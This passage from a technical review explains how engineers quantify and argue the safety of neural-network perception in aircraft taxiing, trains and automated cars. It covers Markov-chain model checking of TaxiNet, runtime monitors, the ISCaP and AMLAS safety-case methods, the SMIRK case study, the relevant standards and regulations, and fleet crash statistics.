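5. A probabilistic model checker called PRISM calculates the chance of eventually reaching a failure state. It works this out from the probabilities rather than by running many simulations.

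The table shows the probabilities for heading.

| True heading | Read as left | Read as straight | Read as right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 95.7% | 4.3% | 0% |
| Straight | 30.4% | 67.5% | 2.1% |
| Right | 10.7% | 37.7% | 51.6% |

Suppose the aircraft is on the centre line and pointing straight ahead. With a probability of about 0.26, TaxiNet reads the position correctly but the heading as left. The controller then steers right, which moves the aircraft into the next band with its nose pointing right. If TaxiNet reads this new state correctly, the controller steers back towards the line. If it misreads the heading as left again, the aircraft may move further out or turn too far.

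This method is appealing because the model's size depends on the number of possible outputs, not on the millions of possible images or the size of the network. PRISM took less than 0.1 seconds for a typical calculation. The method also requires little extra data, because developers routinely produce confusion matrices.

### What the guard changes

Păsăreanu and colleagues also added a runtime monitor, which they call a guard. They used a decision tree to find patterns of neuron values associated with large errors (more than 1 metre in position or 5 degrees in heading). One pattern matched 755 of 5,554 images, and TaxiNet made a large error on all 755. If an image matches a pattern selected for the guard, the system rejects it and takes another image. After a set number of consecutive rejections, the system hands over to the pilot or another fallback.

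The guard accepted 82.1% of the 11,108 images. TaxiNet classified the heading correctly in 76% of the accepted images, compared with 70% of all images. It misclassified the heading in about 58% of the rejected images, nearly twice its overall error rate, so the guard did considerably better than rejecting images at random would have.

The paper shows the failure probabilities only as graphs, so the figures below are calculated from the transition probabilities in the preprint, *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023). They are for an aircraft that starts on the centre line and points straight ahead.

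| Failure | 3 steps, no guard | 3 steps, guard | 29 steps, no guard | 29 steps, guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the taxiway | 0.9% | 0.4% | 21% | 14% |
| Turns more than 35 degrees | 1.7% | 0.8% | 25% | 13% |

These percentages don't describe the real aircraft very well because the model of its movement is very coarse. One wrong command moves the simulated aircraft into the next band. The system also controls the aircraft only between neighbouring waypoints, so Păsăreanu and colleagues consider a short period sufficient. They report that Boeing was more interested in the trends than the exact probabilities and used the confusion matrices to guide retraining.

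The researchers calculated confidence intervals with a second tool, FACT, to account for the limited number of images. The guard reduced the failure probabilities and narrowed the intervals. But the calculation was so demanding that they could not get beyond three steps within two hours, and even that required leaving out errors that never occurred in the test images.

Leaving these errors out made very little difference in the one case the researchers could check, but it would matter more for a very reliable system. TaxiNet never classified a left heading as right in 2,101 images, but by the $3/n$ rule the true probability could still be as high as about 0.14%. In this model, that error can make the controller steer further left and cause an immediate failure. FACT also gave irregular intervals for probabilities of around one in a million, which is close to the train's limit per demand.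 The researchers attribute the irregularity to numerical limits in FACT's optimiser.

The intervals account only for random variation in which images were sampled. Păsăreanu and colleagues assume that the test images are representative and that conditions stay the same, so they call the result an average-case analysis.

### Assuming the worst about the network

Pasareanu's *Compositional Verification and Runtime Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* describes a worst-case analysis of the same aircraft that makes no assumption about the network's error rates. The analysis treats the network's outputs as arbitrary and calculates the weakest assumption about them that guarantees safety, which is the one that rules out only sequences of outputs that could lead to a failure.

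The resulting condition allows many perception errors. Suppose the aircraft is right of the centre line and pointing right. The network may report that the aircraft is on the line and pointing right, that it is right of the line and pointing straight, or its true state. The controller correctly steers left in all three cases. Developers can use such conditions when they train or test the network, to avoid spending effort on errors that have no effect.

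Proving that a large network always satisfies the assumption is impractical, so Pasareanu proposes checking the network's outputs against it while the aircraft is moving. If a sequence of outputs violates the assumption, the system goes to a safe state. Unlike most perception monitors, this one can guarantee safety without an estimate of the network's error rate. However, it may stop the aircraft more often when the network is less accurate.

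The guarantee depends on the model of the aircraft. The monitor receives only the network's outputs, not the true position. But if the starting position is known and the model of the aircraft's movement is exact, the outputs determine the steering commands and therefore the aircraft's path. A gust of wind or a slippery surface could make the aircraft deviate from that path.

The method is much less useful for detecting obstacles, because a boulder's position does not depend on the train's earlier commands. The weakest assumption would be that the network detects every obstacle in time, and no monitor can check that from the network's output alone.

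### Ranges instead of single probabilities

An interval Markov decision process is a compromise between average-case and worst-case analysis. It gives each transition a range of probabilities instead of a single value. Suppose a network makes a certain error on 6 of 200 images of one state. An ordinary Markov chain would use 3%. The interval version would use the 95% confidence interval, from about 1% to 6%. The model checker uses the most dangerous values within the ranges for which the probabilities for each state add up to 1.

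The model also accounts for the detail lost when engineers divide positions into tiles. Two vehicles in the same tile may move to different tiles after the same command because their exact positions differ. The model assigns no probabilities to these outcomes, and the model checker again uses the worst one.

Peper and colleagues use this to get a guarantee with two levels of probability:

$$\Pr\big[\Pr(\text{safe run}) \ge 1-\beta\big] \ge 1-\alpha.$$

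Here $\beta$ is the calculated upper limit on the chance of an unsafe run, not the share of common misses as above, and $1-\alpha$ is the confidence that the ranges contain the true probabilities. The published algorithm accounts for the number of possible estimates in each tile but apparently not for the number of tiles, so the stated confidence seems to apply to each tile rather than to the whole model.

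For each tile, engineers estimate the probability that the ranges still hold in new conditions by combining the counts from new runs with a prior that treats all sets of probabilities as equally likely. The median of these estimates over all tiles, which Peper and colleagues call the conformance confidence, replaces $1-\alpha$ in the guarantee.

The median is a weak basis for a safety claim because it could stay the same even if nearly half of the tiles had no chance of fitting the old model. Peper and colleagues chose it because the lowest value over all tiles is often very low simply for lack of data. Their formal guarantee for new conditions uses the lowest value, which is more conservative.

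In their first case study, an artificial agent has to reach a target within 100 steps without hitting a barrier. It knows its own position but has only a noisy estimate of the target's. With $\alpha = 0.05$, the verified chance of success was at least 69% from the farthest starting point and 84% from the nearest one tested. The agent succeeded in every unshifted test run, so the bounds held but were very loose.

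Conformance was between 65% and 78% in four datasets from the original conditions, and zero in ten datasets with a strong shift, where the actual success rate was between 2.5% and 50.5%. Conformance separated these two groups completely, but the comparison left out smaller shifts, for which engineers would most need a reliable answer. Peper and colleagues excluded them because they could not say conclusively whether the old model still applied.

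The verified result also depended heavily on tile size. The guaranteed chance of success was 3.6% with tiles 1 unit wide, 69.5% with tiles 0.75 units wide, and 99.98% with tiles 0.5 units wide. The last figure conflicts with the main experiment, which used 0.5-unit tiles and gave between 69% and 84%. The paper doesn't explain the difference.

In the second case study, a simulated car had at least a 99.91% chance of reaching the top of a hill within 200 steps from each of two starting states. But in both states the car was already at or near top speed and only a few steps from the goal, so we can infer little from these results about the whole climb.

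Peper and colleagues acknowledge that the method does not yet scale well. The car's model has only two variables but needs 1,008 tiles and about 23,000 transitions. They collected only 100 estimates for each tile, so by the $3/n$ rule an error that never appeared in a tile could still have a probability of 3%.

Engineers can also update the probabilities instead of checking whether the old ones still fit. *Online Controller Synthesis for Robot Collision Avoidance* (Fan and Lin, 2025) uses a Markov chain for a robot that has to avoid another robot. The calculated chance of avoiding a collision was 93.51% with the original confusion matrix. After a distributional shift, the share of impending collisions that the network recognised fell from 95.24% to 7.69%, and the calculated chance of avoiding a collision fell to 78.78%.

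In simulations with shifted data, the unrepaired robot avoided collisions less often than one whose perception component guessed at random. Fan and Lin's system retrained the network and recalculated the controller's settings whenever performance dropped, which brought the average collision-avoidance rate back above 90%. However, the system has to identify which earlier predictions were wrong, and a train could not safely do this for missed obstacles.

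### Errors that last

The weakness of all these models is that they draw a new perception error at each step using only the state in the model. If that state consists of the aircraft's position and heading, a misreading at one step does not make the same misreading more likely at the next step in the model. In reality, the cause of the misreading may still be present and produce it again.

*Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) provides evidence of such a lasting cause in TaxiNet, with separate confusion matrices for bright and dark scenes. When the aircraft was on the centre line and pointing straight ahead, TaxiNet read both values correctly in 964 bright images and misread the heading as left in 44. In dark images, it was correct in 499 and made this error in 621. Darkness lasts much longer than one control step, so an aircraft that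 has just made this error is probably in conditions that will cause it again.

In the original chain, the probability of either type of failure within three steps is about 2.6%. Suppose instead that if TaxiNet misreads a straight heading as left in the first step, it keeps reading the heading as left for all three. The controller usually steers right at once. The aircraft then points right, but the network still outputs left, so the controller either steers further right or lets the aircraft continue away from the line. Nearly 90% of these runs fail within three steps. Since the first misreading has a probability of 0.304, the overall failure probability is at least 27%, ten times the original figure, even though the error rate for a single image of an aircraft pointing straight ahead has not changed.

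The guard's calculation has the same problem. It rejects 17.9% of images, so the chance of ten independent rejections in a row is about 3 in 100 million. But if the first image was rejected because of dirt on the lens, the next nine will probably be rejected too. The system would then hand over to the pilot far more often than the model predicts.

For an obstacle detector, engineers can include persistence with $\Lambda$, the probability of another failure straight after a failure, as they do for tests on correlated frames. With a miss probability of $p$ in the first frame, the probability of missing it in $n$ successive frames is

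$$p\,\Lambda^{n-1}.$$

With $p = 0.02$ and 30 frames, this is about $4 \times 10^{-11}$ if $\Lambda$ is 0.5, $9 \times 10^{-4}$ if it is 0.9, and 0.015 if it is 0.99. Engineers therefore need to measure $\Lambda$ as carefully as $p$.

Even this formula assumes that the chance of another miss does not depend on how long the run of misses has lasted. A better solution is to add the cause of the misses to the model. The aircraft's state could include whether the taxiway is dark, with a separate confusion matrix for each case and a realistic probability that the light changes between steps. This requires more labelled images, and engineers can add only the causes they know about. Using ranges of probabilities allows for error rates that are higher than measured, but it does not account for errors that persist if the model still selects a new value at every step.

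### From overlooked hazards to accidents

On the road, the duration of a perception failure matters because a hazard may disappear before the car reaches it. In *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections*, Popov, Strigini and colleagues (2025) include this in a model of an automated car. The model has eight main states, defined by whether the car is at an intersection or between intersections, whether it is moving above or below 15 m/s, and whether it faces a hazard that requires braking. They estimate most of the transition rates between states from recordings of human drivers.

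When a hazard appears, the car may detect it in time, detect it late or overlook it. An overlooked hazard can lead to an accident or resolve itself, for example if the car ahead speeds up again. A detected hazard can still end in an accident if another vehicle cuts in too closely or the car responds badly. Popov and colleagues class accidents above 15 m/s as serious and those at lower speeds as minor.

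The basic relationship is

$$\lambda_{\text{accident}} = \lambda_h\big[p_o a_o + (1-p_o)\,a_d\big],$$

where $\lambda_h$ is the number of hazards per hour, $p_o$ is the probability that perception overlooks a hazard, and $a_o$ and $a_d$ are the probabilities that an overlooked or a detected hazard ends in an accident.

With the published parameters, a car driving fast between intersections begins to brake for a hazard, without first slowing below 15 m/s, at a rate of about 171 per hour. Popov and colleagues say that matching an average German driver would require fewer than $10^{-5}$ accidents per hour. If one overlooked hazard in 100 ended in an accident (an illustrative figure), and detected hazards never did, perception could overlook no more than about one hazard in 170,000 to stay within that limit. Because hazards are so frequent, the demands on perception are strict even if few overlooked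 hazards end in accidents.

The duration of a failure has an even stronger effect. For fast driving between intersections, the model's parameters imply that a hazard stays overlooked for 0.8 seconds on average before the car either detects it or has an accident. Suppose a hazard leaves 2.4 seconds to react. If the time to late detection follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 0.8 seconds, the car has still not detected the hazard after 2.4 seconds in 5% of cases. With a mean of 1.6 seconds, this rises to 22%. Doubling the average duration therefore makes a dangerous delay more than four times as likely, even if perception overlooks no more hazards than before.

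Improving perception eventually stops reducing the accident rate by much. Suppose one detected hazard in 50 million still ends in an accident, perhaps because of a sudden cut-in. At 171 hazards an hour, this causes $3.4 \times 10^{-6}$ accidents per hour. If one overlooked hazard in 100 ends in an accident, overlooked hazards cause accidents at the same rate when perception overlooks one hazard in 500,000. At that point, even perfect perception would only halve the accident rate, and the developers would have as much to gain by improving how the car responds to the hazards it detects.

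## Making the safety case and keeping it valid

A safety case combines the results of testing, monitoring and modelling in one argument that an assessor can check. It applies only to a particular version of the network, in a particular vehicle and under stated conditions, so engineers have to check after release that its assumptions still hold.

### Claims, argument and evidence

A safety case starts with a claim about the whole system. Engineers break this claim into smaller ones until each is supported by a piece of evidence, such as a test report. Many draw the result in Goal Structuring Notation, which has separate symbols for claims, reasoning, evidence, context and assumptions.

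*The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) follows the computer scientist John Rushby's suggestion that every step between claims should be deductive, so that if the lower claims are true, the upper one must be too. Engineers generalise from samples only at the bottom of the argument, where evidence supports a claim, so an assessor knows where to look for doubt.

Suppose the freight train has a neural network that detects obstacles in camera images, a runtime monitor for that network, and a lidar as a second channel. The train brakes if the network or the lidar detects an obstacle, or if the monitor raises an alarm. The line is fenced, so the train meets an obstacle about once a month instead of twice a day. The test results in this example are invented.

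| Claim | Number | Evidence | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tolerable hazard rate | $10^{-7}$ per hour | Earlier research on freight trains | Few people are at risk |
| Demand rate | At most 1 a month | Records from the line | The fence stays intact |
| Obstacles missed by the network | At most 4% | 6 misses in 300 encounters | The test resembles operation |
| Misses that cause no alarm in time | At most 16% | 90 alarms in 100 recorded misses | Future misses are like these |
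| Remaining obstacles missed by the lidar | At most 1% | No misses in 300 encounters | The lidar does as well when the camera has failed |
| System hazard rate | $8.8 \times 10^{-8}$ per hour | Calculation from the rows above | All of the above |

A month has about 730 hours, so the calculation is

$$\frac{1}{730} \times 0.04 \times 0.16 \times 0.01 = 8.8 \times 10^{-8}.$$

The result is only just within the limit. If the fence deteriorates and the train meets two obstacles a month, the hazard rate rises to $1.8 \times 10^{-7}$, which is too high to support the top claim.

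The lidar claim has the weakest evidence. The 300 encounters show how often the lidar misses obstacles in general, but the argument depends on how often it misses those that the camera network has missed without an alarm. In fog it might miss one in ten of these, which would raise the hazard rate to $8.8 \times 10^{-7}$. Testing the claim directly would take 300 encounters of this kind. They make up at most 0.64% of all encounters, so the engineers would have to stage at least 47,000.

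Each of the three test bounds has 95% confidence, so the chance that at least one of them is too low could be as high as 15%. An assessor should therefore not read the final figure as a 95% bound.

### ISCaP: linking frames to crashes

Salay and colleagues found that most published safety cases for automated driving covered either the whole vehicle or a single component, with little to connect the two. One template's examples were a limit of 89 crashes per million miles for the vehicle and a detector that recognises traffic lights in 87% of the images that contain them. The template did not show how the detector's recognition rate affects the vehicle's crash rate.

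Their own template, the Integration Safety Case for Perception (ISCaP), supplies this link in five steps.

1. The top claim sets a limit $\gamma$ on the probability of a crash caused by perception errors.
2. Engineers divide this limit among dangerous situations, such as turning left across oncoming traffic. They reserve a part, $\gamma_{\text{res}}$, for situations they have not listed.
3. For each situation $i$, they estimate how often it arises ($e_i$), how often the network makes a dangerous series of errors in it ($m_i$), and how often such a series ends in a crash ($c_i$). The argument succeeds if
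$$\gamma_{\text{res}} + \sum_i e_i\,m_i\,c_i \le \gamma.$$
They also have to show that no other series of errors could cause a crash in that situation.
4. They divide $m_i$ by conditions that affect perception but not the driving task, such as glare or a crowded scene.
5. For each condition, a formula converts the error rate per frame into the probability of a dangerous series.

Only the per-frame error rates depend directly on the network. After retraining it, engineers can measure these rates again and recalculate everything that depends on them without changing the structure of the safety argument.

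The list of situations in step 2 is harder to defend. Salay and colleagues suggest using an official American list of pre-crash scenarios, which covers 99.4% of reported crashes of light vehicles, and basing the reserve on the other 0.6%. But those crashes involved human drivers, and an automated car might crash in ways that people rarely do, for example by braking hard for a shadow.

In their case study, Salay and colleagues applied the template to a lidar detector in the stopped-car situation used earlier to explain tolerable failure rates. The detector missed the car ahead in 5.2% of 1,479 ordinary frames and 4.5% of 67 crowded ones. Allowing for sampling error, the upper bounds were 6.7% and 11.0%. A crash requires at least 14 misses, so a small increase in the error rate per frame greatly increases the chance of a crash. Although the detector's observed miss rate was slightly lower in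 crowded scenes, they contributed 89% of the calculated risk while making up at most 4.3% of all scenes.

The cause was a shortage of data. If the researchers had tested 1,479 crowded frames and found the same miss rate, the calculated risk for the same detector would have been about eight times lower. Developers can see from a quantified argument like this one that they should collect more images of crowded scenes before they redesign anything.

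The calculation also treats misses in successive frames as independent. Salay and colleagues acknowledge that this is wrong for unusual cars, which the detector may miss in every frame. If the detector missed one stopped car in 1,000 in this way, the probability of a dangerous series would be at least 0.001 per encounter, ten times the calculated bound. A deductive argument doesn't prevent this kind of error, because every step can be valid even when an input is wrong.

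### The six stages of AMLAS

ISCaP does not cover how developers should collect data or train the network. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, by Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), describes a method for this developed at the University of York. Each of its six stages ends with a standard argument that developers complete with their own evidence.

1. **Scope.** Engineers use the vehicle's hazard analysis to decide what the component must do. For example, when the car is 50 metres from a crossing, the component must identify the pedestrians on or near it and locate them correctly.
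2. **Safety requirements.** They translate this into something they can measure on a network. Each box might have to contain the whole pedestrian and be no more than 10% larger than necessary in any dimension.
3. **Data.** They specify what the images must cover, then collect separate sets for development, internal testing and final verification.
4. **Learning.** They train the network and check it on the internal test set.
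5. **Verification.** They test it on the verification set, which must not have influenced the training in any way.
6. **Deployment.** They install the network in the vehicle and test the complete system in its operational design domain (ODD).

A failure at one stage can send developers back to an earlier one. For example, if the network misses too many children in stage 5, the developers may need new images, a different network or a revised requirement.

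AMLAS takes the acceptable level of risk as an input. Hawkins and colleagues suggest deriving it from a comparable existing system, from safety standards, or from experts and users. In stage 2, the developers must then convert that risk into error rates for the network, and ISCaP is one way to do so.

### SMIRK, a complete published case

Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022), in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, built SMIRK, a pedestrian emergency braking system, and published its code with a full safety case. They believe this was the first comprehensive use of AMLAS by anyone other than its authors. SMIRK runs only in a driving simulator, on a rural road in clear daylight with no other traffic and at most one upright pedestrian. The safety case still needed 34 documents and other pieces of evidence.

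When the radar detects an object that the car would hit within 4 seconds, a network checks the camera image for a pedestrian. An autoencoder then examines the part of the image around the detection. If that part differs too much from the training data, SMIRK does not brake, leaving the driver to react. Borg and colleagues added the autoencoder to prevent needless emergency braking. They judged that a driver could not counteract such braking, whereas a driver can still brake for a pedestrian that SMIRK has missed.

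Engineers who had not helped to develop the network tested it on 208,884 new images.

| Requirement | Limit in the test | Network alone | With monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct detections within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Misses within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Five-frame sequences with two or more misses | At most 3% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

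The testers concluded that SMIRK met all its requirements. The network alone did not, because it produced too many false detections. The monitor solved this problem, but within 80 metres it removed nine correct detections for every false one (2,762 correct and 307 false).

Most of the lost detections, 2,546 of them, were of a construction worker, the only man in the verification images. The training images contained no construction workers, although on a real road they would be among the people most in need of the system. The network still recognised him, but the monitor sometimes rejected him as unfamiliar, and once SMIRK rejects an object, it keeps rejecting it for the rest of the encounter. The project's log of known errors omits this problem, though it lists half-hidden pedestrians, distant children and the monitor's poor performance at close range.

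Another problem is that the test in the last row of the table used a looser limit than the original requirement. The requirement allowed at most 1% of five-frame sequences to contain more than one miss, but the test allowed 3%. SMIRK with its monitor had 2.3%, so it passed the test but failed the original requirement.

Borg and colleagues also ran 25 simulated encounters with pedestrians. SMIRK braked at the first opportunity in all of them, but the car still hit the pedestrian in two, once at 58 km/h with almost no reduction in speed. Both collisions counted as passes because the test required SMIRK only to start braking. The researchers chose the encounters to cover every pair of conditions at least once, so they were not a random sample. Even if they had been, the upper bound on the probability of not braking would be 11%.

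Borg and colleagues acknowledge that they did not analyse how far the safety case would apply to a real vehicle. The simulator contains only what developers put into it. The objects that SMIRK had to ignore were simple shapes such as cones and cubes, so the tests give little evidence of how it would respond to bins, signs or animals. All the simulated pedestrians also had the same radar signature. Some companies were so worried about liability that the project removed most records of who had contributed what, which the researchers accept as a threat to the validity of their work.

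The SMIRK project adapted its error limits from an AMLAS example and earlier research, then checked them in the simulator. It did not derive them from a tolerable accident rate, which is the biggest gap for a probabilistic assessment. SMIRK missed 3.2% of nearby pedestrians, against a limit of 7%, but readers cannot tell how many injuries either rate would cause.

### What standards and regulations require

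The main car standards leave this gap open too. As Werling and colleagues explain, ISO 26262 covers only deviations from the vehicle's specification. If the specification does not require the car to slow for potholes, developers following the standard don't have to analyse that hazard. The standard also calls for developers to correct every error they find, which isn't possible for a perception network.

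ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise even though nothing has broken, such as when a camera network works as designed but cannot recognise a pedestrian in glare. *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality for Automated Driving Systems* (Patel, Jung and Khatun, 2025) describes how the standard sorts driving scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. Developers have to reduce the risk from both known and unknown hazardous scenarios. For highly automated cars, the standard suggests deriving component limits from a limit for the vehicle, but Werling and colleagues find it vague about how to do this. ISO/PAS 8800 assumes that the component limits have already been derived.

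On 24 June 2026, a UN forum adopted the first global regulation for fully automated driving, according to Global Issues' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). Xinhua's *UN official hails 1st global driverless vehicle rules, praises China's role* (2026) reports that manufacturers need audited safety processes and must present structured evidence that the system poses no unreasonable risk. WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026) adds that the system must drive at least as well as a competent human.

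Reports differ on when the regulation takes effect. WAM said in about a month, while a UN official quoted in The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* expected January 2027. The forum adopted identical rules under two international agreements with different members, which may explain the conflicting dates. Only the older agreement, from 1958, requires countries to accept one another's approvals. The United States, China and Canada belong to the newer agreement.

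| Framework | Status | Numerical target | Monitoring while driving | Safety case | After release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Standard, 2018 | For random hardware faults only | For faults | Yes | Field monitoring |
| ISO 21448 | Standard, 2022 | Developer sets a criterion | A possible measure | Yes | Field monitoring |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Guidance, 2024 | Taken from the vehicle level | A possible measure | Yes | Field monitoring |
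| UL 4600 | Voluntary US standard | Developer sets and defends it | Developer justifies the choice | Yes | Safety performance indicators |
| EU 2022/1426 | In force, amended in 2026 | Indicative: $10^{-7}$ deaths per hour | Must recognise the limits of its ODD | Audited safety documentation | Reports to authorities |
| UN regulation | Adopted in June 2026 | As good as a competent human driver | Must recognise the limits of its ODD | Yes | Monitoring and reporting |
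| EN 50129 (rail) | Standard, 2018 | Tolerable hazard rate | For hardware faults | Yes | Under a companion standard, EN 50126 |
| EASA guidance (aviation) | Guidance | Existing aircraft targets | Of operating limits | No, a list of objectives | Continuous safety assessment |

None of these frameworks prescribes a miss rate for a perception network or a minimum performance for a monitor. The developer proposes the numbers, and the assessor has to decide whether they are good enough.

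Aviation has moved cautiously. *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (2023) notes that the first usable guidance from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) covered only systems that assist a human. The standards bodies EUROCAE and SAE have also worked on ED-324/ARP6983, a joint standard for developing machine learning for aircraft.

### The dispute over numbers

Critics object that failure probabilities for trained networks look much more precise than they are. Salay and colleagues' bound for the stopped car, $2.20 \times 10^{-7}$ per frame, has three significant figures, but a few unusual cars could make the true value ten times higher. Borg and colleagues cite researchers who argue that a network's accuracy figures cannot establish that a system is safe.

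Werling and colleagues reply that the uncertainty exists whether or not anyone calculates it. They distinguish randomness in the world, such as whether a pedestrian steps into the road, from ignorance, which more data can reduce. Engineers can include both in a calculation, then vary each input to see which input affects the risk most. The nuclear power and aviation industries have long relied on similar methods.

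The defenders have the better argument here, as long as they publish their assumptions with the result. A rough calculation can show that a design is far from adequate, or that one untested assumption matters more than all the others. It is much weaker evidence that a system is safe, because an overlooked cause of failure will almost always make the true risk higher than the calculated one.

The second criticism concerns safety cases in general. The people who write them usually set out to show that a system is safe, so they tend to look for supporting evidence and interpret doubtful results favourably. The SMIRK case suggests that this worry is justified even when the researchers have no product to sell. Borg and colleagues tested the system against a weaker limit than the one they had written down, counted two collisions as passes and did not log the monitor's problem with the construction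 worker. Outsiders can find these weaknesses only because the researchers published their data in detail, which few manufacturers do.

Assurance 2.0, developed by Rushby and Robin Bloomfield, is meant to counter this bias. Engineers have to record reasons why a claim might be false, called defeaters, and explain how they dealt with each one. In the SMIRK case, a defeater might have been that the monitor rejects people whose clothing was absent from the training images. The engineers could have checked this by comparing how often the monitor rejected each type of pedestrian. If they cannot rule out a defeater, it stays in the safety case as a known weakness. The method still depends on somebody thinking of the objection, so it works best when people who want to find faults write some of the defeaters.

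Independent assessment has the same purpose. SMIRK's testers did not help develop the network, but they belonged to the same research project and used its definitions of success. An outside assessor should see the raw counts, choose some of the tests and be free to reject those definitions.

### Keeping the case valid after release

A safety performance indicator is a measurement that shows whether an assumption in the safety case still holds. Engineers decide in advance on a threshold and on what they will do if the indicator crosses it. In the train example, the operator can count the obstacles on the fenced line. If the true rate is one a month, the chance of meeting 12 or more in six months is about 2%. A count of 12 would therefore be a good reason to inspect the fence and reduce the train's speed, even if the train had detected every obstacle.

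The operator can also count how often the lidar reports an obstacle that the camera network misses. A fleet of 50 trains would meet about 100 obstacles in two months. If the network misses 4% of them, the chance of eight or more misses is about 5%. This count can show that the network has got worse, but it excludes obstacles that both sensors miss, which leave no record unless a train hits them or someone reports them.

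The Tesla visibility crashes described earlier contradicted one such assumption, that the system would recognise poor visibility early enough to warn the driver. A manufacturer could test this assumption without waiting for crashes by selecting recorded trips with low sun or fog and measuring how often, and how early, the system warned the driver.

A software update can invalidate evidence even when nothing outside the vehicle has changed, so engineers have to repeat the affected tests. Salvi and colleagues designed their fuzzy monitor to accommodate such updates. Engineers can retrain it along with the network, calculate a new error rate for each group of driving conditions, and have a person review the results before they enter the safety case.

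Updating the network alone may not solve a problem. If SMIRK's developers added construction workers only to the network's training images, the autoencoder would still flag the workers as unfamiliar and could cancel the braking as before.

Regulators are beginning to require this kind of follow-up. The UN regulation requires manufacturers to monitor and report how their vehicles perform in service, and each vehicle must store safety-relevant data. The EU-funded project CERTAIN is designing a system to collect and assess this information throughout a vehicle's life, because today's periodic inspections were not designed for automated driving. However, *After-deployment continuous assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (Connected Automated Driving, April 2026) still described safety assessment of vehicles in use as conceptual rather than operational. Manufacturers may therefore have to report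 before authorities have an established way to evaluate the reports.

### What fleet statistics reveal

Operators' published safety cases contain little about perception. For example, the self-driving company Aurora published a framework in 2021 that starts from the claim that its system is acceptably safe. Salay and colleagues found that the supporting claims were very general, such as that the engineering process is appropriate, and did not cover individual components. Outsiders therefore depend mostly on crash statistics.

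Robotaxi fleets are beginning to drive enough hours to provide useful evidence about the safety of whole vehicles. The Korea Herald cites an International Energy Agency estimate that private robotaxi fleets in China and the United States reached 8,000 vehicles in 2025. If each drove for 10 hours a day, they would cover about 29 million hours in a year. By the $3/n$ rule, a year without a death would support a bound of about $10^{-7}$ deaths per hour, the EU's indicative value. A company with 1,000 cars would need eight years to support the same bound, and it would probably replace its software many times in that period.

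Combining the fleets could also hide one dangerous operator behind a good overall result. A fair comparison with human drivers requires the same definition of a crash as well as the same driving conditions. Robotaxi companies may record minor bumps that human drivers never report, which would make the robotaxis look worse.

Even an accurate crash rate is a poor measure of perception. Suppose two companies' cars each meet 100 hazards an hour and crash once every million hours. The first company's network misses one hazard in 10,000, but its cars drive so slowly that only one missed hazard in 10,000 ends in a crash. The second company's network misses one hazard in a million, and one in 100 of those ends in a crash. If the first company moves to faster roads, where one in 100 of its missed hazards ends in a crash, its crash rate will rise a hundredfold, which no one could have predicted from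 its earlier crash statistics alone.

Many dangerous errors could also occur in a year without deaths. If one dangerous miss in 1,000 is fatal, a year without deaths would be consistent, at 95% confidence, with up to about 3,000 such misses across the 8,000 robotaxis. The operators' records of late detections, hard braking and disagreements between sensors would reveal many of these misses. Assessors need access to those records, and to the mileage in each set of conditions, to judge whether the perception claims in a safety case still hold.
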